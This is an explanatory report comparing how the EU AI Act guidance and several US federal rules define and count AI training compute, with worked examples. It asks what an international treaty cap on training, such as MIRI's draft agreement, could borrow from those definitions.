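# What an international cap on AI training can take from domestic definitions of training compute

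## What is training compute, and why do laws and draft treaties count it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The models at issue here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions, and training the largest models takes more than 10^25 operations in total (a one followed by twenty-five zeros). Since 2023, authorities in the European Union and the United States have used figures of about this size to decide which developers must notify a regulator, test their models or assess risks.

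Some researchers want to go further, with a treaty that bans anyone from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a later one, written as a full treaty text with numbers. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Negotiators of any such treaty would need an exact rule for what counts towards the total, and domestic law already offers several.

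### Counting operations

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP count is a total, whereas the FLOP per second that chip makers quote measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance that a car has travelled; the per-second figure would then be its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A developer would need some 4,000 of these chips for three months to reach 10^25 FLOP, and in practice more, because real training runs reach only part of a chip's top speed.

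For language models there is a shortcut that requires no knowledge of the hardware. Text enters training as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model first makes a forward pass, the calculation that yields a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. A backward pass follows, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, and it costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

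C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the developer runs the same text through the model several times, D includes every repetition. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

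The formula leaves out some of the work, mainly a part that grows with the length of the texts, but the error is small for ordinary text lengths. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, checked the formula against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, P should include only the active ones.

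The formula can also estimate the largest model that a cap would allow. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens could have about 50 billion parameters. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount that the Llama figure implies, it could have only about 11 billion.

### The parts of a training process

The formula describes a single run on a known quantity of text, and few finished models come out of a single run.

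Pre-training is the first large run, on general data, and it has normally consumed most of the compute. Post-training then refines the model through fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. A year later Erben and colleagues reported that post-training had taken about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. They said they would not have expected this a year earlier, though it is only one model and most developers publish no breakdown.

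Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. Generation takes only forward passes, so producing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, if the generating model and the model being trained are the same size. But developers often discard much of the output. A developer that keeps a tenth of it uses more than three times as much compute to generate the data as to train once on what it keeps, and the 6PD formula leaves out all the compute used for generation.

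In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, known as the parent or teacher. The smaller model's training run may use little compute even though the teacher's used an enormous amount. Auxiliary models help to train another model without being part of the product. The standard example is a reward model, which scores the answers of the model in training so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. It takes compute to train, and more each time it scores an answer.

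A counting rule has to settle which of these items belong in the total. The existing rules give different answers, and some give none.

### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators can use training compute because it can be known before a model is trained. Testing would be a better way to find out whether a model is dangerous, but it requires a finished model. The biggest runs occupy thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so developers work out the total compute in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main run begins that the run will cross a legal threshold. In a post on its choice of thresholds, MIRI argues for a compute cap for the same reason. It would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure those until training is over, and MIRI thinks it may then be too late to contain a dangerous model.

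Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A company that rents out computing power can tell how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler count this among the main attractions of the measure, and suggest that it could support commitments between states as well as between companies. It is harder to say how well such checks would work against a developer or government with something to hide.

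Training compute is also linked to capability. For a given training method, more compute lowers a model's loss, the measure of error in its predictions, so regularly that researchers speak of scaling laws. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs go with lower loss. Skill at particular tasks improves less smoothly. During the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the smaller versions could barely do arithmetic, and according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The link with capability makes compute fairly hard to game, because a developer who cuts it without improving the method gets a weaker model. It is easier to hold down a test score on purpose.

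Cost also rises with compute, so a legislator can use a compute threshold to target rich developers and spare universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing power costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26. Those estimates assume a rental rate they describe as optimistic and leave out staff and earlier experiments. A threshold becomes less useful for sparing small organisations as chips get cheaper or as the threshold is lowered. MIRI estimates that a run at its proposed cap would cost around a million dollars, which many more organisations could afford.

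The main limitation of training compute is that it is only a crude proxy for danger, partly because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year.

### The figures, and what happens when a developer crosses them

The table lists the main figures. A trigger is a figure above which duties begin, and a cap is one above which training is forbidden.

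| Instrument | Figure (FLOP) | Status | Kind | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Trigger | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities"; notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked | Trigger | Reports to the federal government |
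| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | State law | Trigger | The model counts as a "frontier model" |
| New York and Illinois | Set in each state's own definition | State measures | Trigger | Duties on the developer |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^22 | Proposed | Trigger | Monitoring, and approval before the run |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^23, post-training only | Proposed | Cap | Prohibition |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 | Proposed | Cap | Prohibition |

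The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model whose training took more than that normally counts as "general-purpose", and so falls under the basic duties for such models, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it when he took office in 2025. The Californian figure in the table comes from a reader's comment beneath MIRI's post, and according to that comment it includes fine-tuning. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, also used 10^26, but the governor vetoed it.

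The 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP model from the Commission's example would need approval under MIRI's draft but would fall below every other general figure in the table. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's trigger and below the American ones, and it used about 38 times as much compute as the draft's cap allows. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is also above the cap. MIRI deliberately set the cap below the leading models. It argues that the world should stop well short of a dangerous system because nobody knows how much compute one would take. It also calls its numbers guesses that negotiators would have to revisit.

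When a compute threshold is a trigger, a developer may keep training after crossing it but must give the authority something, such as a notice, a test result or a plan. If the count is off by a third, the authority receives one notice too many or too few. In the EU, the Commission can still act if a notice is missing, because it can also classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. A cap has no such fallback, so the same error can decide whether a run was lawful and, under a treaty, whether a state has breached its obligations.

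Heim and Koessler see this difference as a reason to keep compute in the first role. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only light and provisional requirements, and that compute should serve as an "initial filter", after which evaluations determine what a developer must do. MIRI replies, in effect, that evaluation comes after training, when the danger may already exist. The disagreement is largely about whether it is safe to wait for the finished model, and a better definition of compute would not resolve it.

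The definition of training compute matters to whoever has to apply a threshold, and it matters more because the thresholds are so far apart. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that one stage of Llama's post-training, supervised fine-tuning, used 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 1% of the model's total, so a regulator with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could leave it out without changing any result. Under MIRI's draft, the same fine-tuning would be illegal by itself, at more than three times the cap on post-training. Legislators wrote the existing definitions to decide who must report, so treaty negotiators would have to work out how far the same wording can be used to decide who must stop.

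## What does the EU count towards a model's training compute?

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. The Act's articles do not define "cumulative". According to Recital 111, one of the numbered statements that come before the articles and help courts interpret them, the total covers work done before deployment that is "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

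This wording leaves much unclear about which compute counts. Developers also intend their failed experiments to lead to a better model, so a test based on purpose has no obvious limit. Deployment is an awkward cut-off too, because developers keep training many models after release.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives much of the detail. The guidelines do not bind providers (the Act's word for those who develop models and put them on the market), and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act on the basis of the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. The annex therefore commits only the Commission, which reserves the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines. In August 2026 the Commission's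 download page still offered the July 2025 text.

Treaty negotiators would also need rules that a foreign inspector could apply. An inspector can count chips, read logs and open files, but cannot see what a developer intended.

### The general rule and its two meanings

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. It gave examples of what counts and what need not, rather than a complete list, because training methods vary widely and change quickly. The rule is firmest for compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. All of it counts, except compute used to recalculate intermediate results that the computer discarded to save memory.

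This part of the rule ignores purpose, so it goes further than the recital. Fine-tuning a model only to make it refuse dangerous requests is hardly meant to enhance its capabilities, but it counts because it updates parameters. Erben and colleagues defend this result, arguing that safety training is often hard to tell apart from other training and can itself add capabilities. But it gives a developer just below the threshold a reason to skip a little safety work. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, gives a similar warning about companies that modify existing models. The rule on parameter updates is about as easy to check as a counting rule can be, since an inspector with the training logs could check the total from the model's size and the number of tokens.

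The Commission uses "training compute" in two senses in its guidelines. For the general-purpose threshold of 10^23 FLOP, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts the cumulative total, including, for example, compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to update parameters and 4 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic data. The cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23, but the model stays under the lower threshold because only the 8 × 10^22 counts there. The Commission does not explain the difference, but it says it wants a criterion for general-purpose models that is simple to check, since many small developers have to apply it. If a treaty borrowed the phrase "training compute" without specifying which meaning it intended, parties could dispute whether compute for synthetic data counts.

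### Data that a model makes for itself

Where compute helps a model without updating its parameters, the general rule gives little guidance. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben and colleagues propose a more definite test. They start from inclusion by default, so that a technique counts unless there is a clear ground for leaving it out, because they expect developers to invent techniques faster than regulators can list them. For a doubtful case they would have the developer answer two questions:

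1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

The computation counts if and only if the answer to at least one of these questions is yes. In practice, the second question is whether the product would be just as useful for training some other model. If it would, they treat it as an ordinary dataset.

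Erben and colleagues try the test on AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go purely by playing against itself. For each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the result took about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. They count the search because the positions' value for training depended on the program's state at that moment, and they would be much less useful for training a different program.

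AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but the same pattern occurs in reinforcement learning for language models, where the model writes many answers and learns from their scores. The Commission's annex does not mention self-play or reinforcement learning, but its general rule almost certainly covers both, since the generated data contributes to the model's capabilities. This compute is harder to inspect because a chip generating answers for training does the same kind of work as a chip generating answers for customers. An inspector would need records that connect the answers to a training run.

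To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would also let a provider skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for the figures. They chose 20% because two reasonable methods of estimating the same run can differ by about that much even after averaging. This exemption does little harm where thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but under a cap, a developer that used the full 20% could exceed the limit by a quarter without having to itemise the excess.

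### Synthetic data

Inclusion by default counts less of the compute used to generate synthetic data than the European Commission's rule does. If the data is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples that the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. If the data is public, the developer need not count the compute, because the data may be impossible to tell apart from other public material.

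The exemption for public synthetic data was new in the final text. In the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, opened in April 2025 by the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), the compute used to generate synthetic data counted whatever the data's origin. The AI Office recognised that a provider who had bought a dataset, or had used another company's model to make one, might not know how many outputs the maker had rejected, and it proposed to accept reasonable estimates. The final annex omits that passage, and providers now rely on a general permission to estimate the total within a 30% margin. The compute used to generate private data from an outside supplier clearly counts, but the provider may have no good way to find out how much was used.

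*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asks the Commission to drop the tracking of synthetic-data compute altogether. It argues that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mix, and that they cannot isolate the compute behind the part they do use. This is one submission and may not speak for the industry. The Commission did not grant the request, and its rule on discarded samples weakens the argument, because a developer that counts everything it generated does not need to know which part it used.

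Erben and colleagues would also leave out reusable synthetic data, for better reasons. Such data can be stored for years and then used to train several different models, as human-written text can. The compute behind a sample also depends on how strictly the developer filters, so the same sentence might account for ten or a hundred times the compute used to generate it. They mention UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers whose makers used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. They also worry about unequal treatment of companies that generate data in-house and companies that buy it. But they concede that Recital 111 counts synthetic data generation, and the Commission could hardly have followed their advice without setting the recital aside.

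The annex has no rule for a dataset that goes into several models, so it is unclear whether its full compute counts towards each one. It also does not say who must have published a public dataset, or when. On a literal reading, a provider could publish its own synthetic data and subtract the compute from its total. The Commission might well treat that as evasion, but it would have to base that argument on the recital and the general rule. An inspector could at least check whether a dataset is public on a given day.

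The remaining difficulty is distinguishing filtered samples from failed experiments. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic samples that are later discarded, but leaves out failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. A developer who keeps 10 samples out of 100 therefore counts the compute for all 100, while one who keeps none counts nothing. If the first developer had split the work into ten batches and kept one, it might call the other nine failed experiments, and its chip logs would look the same either way.

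### Teachers and reward models

The European Commission does not count the compute used to train a parent model in distillation, or to train auxiliary models such as reward models and value functions, which predict how well an attempt is likely to turn out. It gives no reason for either exclusion, but Erben and colleagues offer one that would fit both. They argue that even with complete records, it would be exceptionally hard to work out how the compute used to train a helper model turns into better data for the model it helps. The records are also often missing, because the helper is a commercial model whose maker publishes no figures.

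Both exclusions cover only the training of the helper, not running it. If a teacher generates text for a student model and the text stays private, the teacher's forward passes count as synthetic data generation. The annex does not name the case where a teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, or where a reward model supplies only a score, though the general rule seems to include both. Erben and colleagues count the compute for running a helper, but not for training it, when the helper no longer changes and its output is specific to the model in training. When two models train together and each depends on the other, they count the training of both. This happens in a generative adversarial network, where one model produces imitations, such as pictures, while the other learns to detect them. The Commission's exclusion for auxiliary models has no exception for models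 that train together.

Erben and colleagues work through one case in detail, the training of the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 405B with Direct Preference Optimisation. In this method, the developers collect prompts and have both the model and a pool of outside models answer them. Another strong model grades the answers, and the developers pair useful answers with less useful ones. A frozen copy of the model then calculates how likely it would have been to give each answer, and the model in training learns to prefer the useful ones. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to produce the prompts, answers, grades and pairs, because another developer could reuse them. They count the compute for the training and for the frozen copy's calculation, which has no value for any other model.

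They count about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 for the whole model. The method raised the model's aggregate test score from 58.2 to 61.2. They warn that a technique that takes so little compute may still improve a particular capability that matters for risk. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to write the answers would also count, provided the developers kept the answers private.

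In the annex, the Commission says that a parent model's training need not count, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This could cause trouble when a developer pre-trains a large model and distils it into a smaller version for release. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, which would include the large run in the total, but the exclusion for parents would remove it. The guidelines do not resolve the conflict, and the choice between the two rules could change the total by a factor of ten or more.

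Excluding the compute of parent models has limited consequences for the EU, because a provider that puts a very large teacher on the market has duties for that model anyway. Under a treaty, any new teacher would have to respect the cap, but teachers from before the treaty could go on producing training data. An inspector would struggle to prove that they had because, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is difficult to audit a dataset for synthetic content and to guess which model produced it.

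### Merged models

Developers sometimes build a model by merging the parameters of existing models or by starting from parameters that are already trained. The European Commission counts the compute that went into the original parameters. It gives no separate reason for this, but the rule fits its general approach, since that compute contributed to the new model's capabilities.

The annex does not address compute that could be counted more than once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes two versions of it with another 5 × 10^23 each, and averages the two versions into one model. If the base counts once, the total is 9 × 10^24. If the full history of each version counts, the total is 1.7 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, and the Commission would probably do the same.

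They are more lenient about mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to only a few of their many component networks. For one assembled from ten existing models of 10^25 FLOP each, they would count only the largest component's 10^25 FLOP instead of the combined 10^26. They reason that such a model mostly draws on abilities its components already had. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, and suggest that regulators return to the question if anyone does. The AI Office's consultation draft named mixture-of-experts as a technique for which the training of all the original models counts. The final text still covers the use of pre-existing weights but no longer names the technique.

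An inspector could ask to see the component models' files, but these would not reveal how much compute went into a component that the developer had downloaded. For that, the inspector would have to rely on whatever the component's maker had disclosed.

### Tests and research

The European Commission does not count compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because purely diagnostic work does not make the model more capable. But developers often turn the failures they find into new training examples, and it is unclear from the annex whether the compute used to find those failures then counts.

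The Commission also leaves out compute that improves a model only through lessons that people learn from it. Its main example is research into more efficient training. Erben and colleagues say that experimental branches consume significant compute, but they would also leave it out because such work advances the field in general more than any one model.

The AI Office's consultation draft used a date to decide what counted. It left out anything the developer did before the large pre-training run, such as prototyping, small test runs and tuning settings. An inspector could check that date, because the moment when thousands of chips start on a single job should show up in logs and probably in electricity use. The final rule instead depends on whether an experiment helped only through what people learned from it, and the developer's own staff may disagree about that. This is arguably fairer,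 since work done before the main run can feed straight into the model, but it is much harder to check from outside.

The end of the count is unclear, as is the beginning. Recital 111 counts compute only up to deployment, but the Commission tells providers to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which it takes to continue after release. The AI Office's draft expressly excluded scaffolding, the software around a finished model that improves its results in use. The final annex does not mention scaffolding, but the recital's reference to deployment presumably excludes it.

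### A worked total

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the 6PD formula this takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training takes another 3 × 10^24, all of it for parameter updates. For training material the developer also uses private text that a different model, with 400 billion parameters, has written. That model wrote 2 trillion tokens, and at two operations per parameter per token the writing took

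2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The sum is 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. Pre-training and post-training alone come to 9 × 10^24, so the model crosses the line only because the synthetic data counts. Small changes to the rule or the facts produce quite different totals:

| Counting rule | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, private data | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |
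| European Commission, if the data is public | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Only the samples that the developer kept, if it kept a tenth | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission, plus the training of the model that wrote the data (taken as 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 4.9 × 10^25 | Yes |

Even if Erben and colleagues counted the synthetic data, it would make up about 15% of the total, so the developer would not have to track it in detail under their 20% allowance.

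The final text also changes when the developer must notify. In the consultation draft, the AI Office expected providers to estimate only their pre-training compute before the main run. This developer would have estimated 6 × 10^24, and would have had to notify only once it knew that the total would pass the threshold. The Commission now asks for an estimate of the whole cumulative total before the main run starts. If the developer has already planned its post-training and synthetic data, it must notify within two weeks, and it would report 1.1 × 10^25, since the Commission wants two significant figures.

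The synthetic data would be the hardest part of the total for an inspector to confirm. Erben and colleagues put the top speed of an NVIDIA H100, a common training chip, at close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At half that speed, 1,000 such chips would need about five weeks to generate the 2 trillion tokens. If the developer did this in its own data centre, the inspector could find the work in the chip logs, though perhaps not its purpose. If the developer bought the text from the company that runs the larger model, that company would have the logs, which might be in another country and date from a year before training began.

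## How did US federal rules count compute when they required reports and when they prohibited?

The US government included compute thresholds in four federal instruments between October 2023 and January 2025. Two required developers to report to the government. The other two restricted American investors and exporters. These are closer to a treaty's cap, because an investor or exporter would break the law if the count came out too high. None of the four limited the size of model that American companies could train. The rules use "operations" instead of FLOP because they count integer as well as floating-point arithmetic, but the totals are comparable.

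### Reports to the Department of Commerce

In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden told the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers cannot apply that test to a model they have yet to train, so Biden added a compute threshold for use until Commerce issued its own conditions. Companies had to report on any model whose training used "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. For models trained on primarily biological sequence data, such as genomes, the figure was 10^23.

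Biden's order defined a floating-point operation but not training. It also didn't say how to determine whether data was "primarily" biological. A developer could measure the biological share by the number of tokens or by the operations spent on them, and the two shares would differ for a model that went through its biological data several times.

Commerce first sent a mandatory survey, in January 2024, to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). American companies and individuals would have to notify the Department each quarter if they had conducted, or planned within six months, "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". Officials would then send questions about the company's security, its control of the model's weights (the trained parameters) and the results of its safety tests. The company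 would have 30 days to answer and, if its answers were incomplete, 14 days to correct them. Commerce expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. It left the biological models to a separate survey.

The proposal settled some points that the order had left open. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and many chips do this in one step, called a multiply-accumulate. Commerce counted it as two operations. A treaty would need the same rule, because otherwise a developer could count each step as one operation and report a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25, below the threshold. Commerce also defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, which puts post-training within the definition.

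It is less clear whether Commerce would have added post-training compute to pre-training compute. It used one definition for both "training" and "training run", and the threshold applied to a run. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. If the whole process is one run, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer has to notify. If each stage is a separate run, neither reaches the threshold. Commerce did not mention synthetic data or distillation. A model does not learn from data while it generates text for another model to train on, so the definition probably excludes the compute used to generate that text.

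In one respect the proposal was wider than the EU's rule. Conducting a run above the threshold would have triggered a duty to notify Commerce, even if the run failed and the company discarded the model. The European Commission counts only compute that contributed to the developer's final model. Commerce's approach would suit an inspector better, since an inspector can see that thousands of chips ran for two months and would not have to decide whether the result was useful.

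Commerce also asked for notice of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. It specified "without sparsity", which rules out the higher speeds that chip makers quote for calculations that skip zeros. A cluster at that threshold could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days, so officials would learn from the notices who could make a reportable run quickly.

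Commerce never finalized the proposal. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed the proposal's basis, but legislators in several states later used the 10^26 figure.

### The ban on some investments in Chinese AI

The first federal prohibition with a compute figure applies to investment. In August 2023 Biden declared a national emergency over American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) put his order into effect from 2 January 2025. The regulations, known as Part 850, cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. They require Americans to notify Treasury of some investments and prohibit others.

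For AI, the ban applies to investments in a company that develops a system "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^25 computational operations. The threshold is 10^24 for systems trained primarily on biological sequence data, according to the National Law Review, a legal news service. If the ban does not apply, an investor must still notify Treasury when the system was trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rules also cover deals involving systems intended for certain uses, such as military ones, regardless of compute.

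The two tiers' compute thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, as are the monitoring threshold and the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Some commenters wanted Treasury to drop the notification tier because, they said, it would do nothing about the threat. Treasury kept it, arguing that notices would show officials the number and kind of such deals and inform later policy.

This rule binds "U.S. persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone in the United States. It does not limit the size of model a Chinese developer may train, but U.S. persons may not buy shares in such a developer, set up a joint venture with it or make certain loans to it. Treasury can impose civil penalties, refer criminal cases to the Attorney General and force an investor to undo a deal.

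Treasury's investment ban describes its compute threshold in almost the same words as Biden's reporting order, but the figure is lower and the consequence much heavier. CustomsMobile's *Subpart B—Definitions*, an unofficial online copy of the regulations, lists definitions of "AI system" and "develop" but none of "computing power". From the wording alone, an investor cannot tell whether the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts toward the total, or how to treat a Chinese company that downloads a model someone else trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations and adds a little training of its own.

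### What an investor has to know

Treasury applied the ban only to investors who knew the relevant facts. An investor "knows" a fact if it has actual knowledge of it, is aware that it is highly probable, or has reason to know it. "Reason to know" covers an investor that would have learned the fact through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" but did not make one.

Commenters objected that often only the Chinese company had the facts they needed, and that it might regard them as trade secrets. Some said there were obstacles to making any inquiries in China. They asked for a safe harbour, a guarantee against enforcement for investors who took certain steps, such as obtaining written assurances or asking the company a standard list of questions. One commenter wanted Treasury to judge investors only on the information they already had.

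The U.S. Department of the Treasury refused to include a safe harbour or prescribe particular steps. It added a paragraph committing itself to consider all relevant facts and circumstances when judging whether an inquiry was good enough. It accepted that some information would be hard to get, and suggested that an investor who saw no warning signs might ask the other side for representations and warranties, which are contractual promises that certain facts are true.

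Suppose a Chinese company tells an investor that its model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, when the true total is 2 × 10^25. If the investor asked sensible questions and the answer did not look suspicious, Treasury would probably find that the investor did not know the true total. The investor does not have to calculate the total itself, so the vague phrase does less harm than it might.

A knowledge standard would help much less under a cap on training. Developers hold their own logs, so they usually know what their chips did. They may not know which of those operations the law counts, and they could not learn that from even a careful inquiry into the facts. A treaty could excuse a developer that honestly misread the counting rule, but developers near the limit would then have reason to prefer a vague rule.

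One commenter argued that emergency powers could not support Treasury's rule, because they do not extend to exchanges of information and the rule was really aimed at the expertise and contacts that come with American money. Treasury replied that it regulated only transactions, and that giving a company access to expertise was not a covered transaction. In December 2025 Congress put the controls into statute by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The new investment act requires Treasury to write new regulations. Part 850 was still in place in March 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy.

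### The export control on model weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued a much fuller counting rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the framework concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the list of goods and technology that need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of a model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'", unless the developer had published them.

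The Bureau chose this figure because weights from smaller runs were already stored around the world, so controlling them would be pointless. It set a presumption of denial for most countries, meaning officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, got a presumption of approval, and companies based there could often receive weights without a licence.

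The control restricted exporters, so an American company could train a model of any size at home and sell access to it abroad over the internet, as long as the weights stayed in the United States. The rule did affect some training elsewhere, because it also covered weights that a foreign company produced on chips subject to American export controls. Companies in the allied countries that bought chips without a licence had to promise not to rent customers from other countries enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. That promise is the part of the rule most like a limit on training, and the company making it would have to count the compute before the run took place.

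Unlike Treasury, the Bureau attached no knowledge condition to its entry for weights, so an exporter that miscounted compute would still need a licence. To make up for this, the Bureau let exporters ask it for a classification in advance, or rely on published guidance or technical opinions from other government bodies. A treaty could offer developers a similar ruling before a training run begins.

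### What the Bureau counted

The Bureau of Industry and Security counted the mathematical operations of pre-training and all later training, including fine-tuning, in a single total, which removes the earlier reporting proposal's ambiguity about separate runs. The bureau illustrated the count with a one-layer model and arrived at the 6PD formula that the European Commission also uses.

Exporters had to count the operations a training process requires "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". The Bureau did not explain the phrase, but it seems to mean that the total should depend on the model's mathematics and not on how efficiently the chips carried it out. If so, operations that a developer repeats to save memory would not count, as they do not in the EU.

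The Bureau left out the collection and curation of training data but included some synthetic data. The test had several steps:

1. Find the share of training operations that involved unpublished data written by a single model. If it is ten per cent or less, add nothing.
2. If it is more than ten per cent, add the operations used to generate the data.
3. If the weights of the model that wrote the data are also unpublished, add all the operations used to train that model.

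The last step counts the parent model's training compute, which the EU's rule does not. This makes distillation much less useful for avoiding the threshold. Otherwise, a developer with a very large private model could train a smaller one on its outputs and export the smaller model freely. The Bureau treated different checkpoints and fine-tuned variants as one model, so a developer could not divide the data among near-identical teachers to keep each one's share below ten per cent.

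But the test can make the count jump suddenly. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and a private teacher model of the same size took 6 × 10^25. If the teacher's text accounts for 9% of the training operations, the total stays at 8 × 10^25 and the developer can export the weights without a licence. If it accounts for 11%, the developer must add about 3 × 10^24 for writing the text and 6 × 10^25 for training the teacher, which brings the total to about 1.4 × 10^26. The count rises by nearly 80% because of two more percentage points of synthetic data, so a developer would presumably plan to keep the share at 9%.

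The Bureau also specified that when a developer uses several private teachers whose data exceeds the ten per cent, only the teacher with the largest training total counts. It is unclear whether this covers two unrelated teachers with 8% each, which exceed ten per cent together but not alone. If it does not, a developer could avoid the test entirely by using more teachers.

Curation causes a similar difficulty. A developer might use a large model to read human text and pick out the best tenth, which looks like curation, or use the same model to write new text, which is generation. The Bureau left curation out of its count, but an inspector could not easily tell the two apart by watching the chips.

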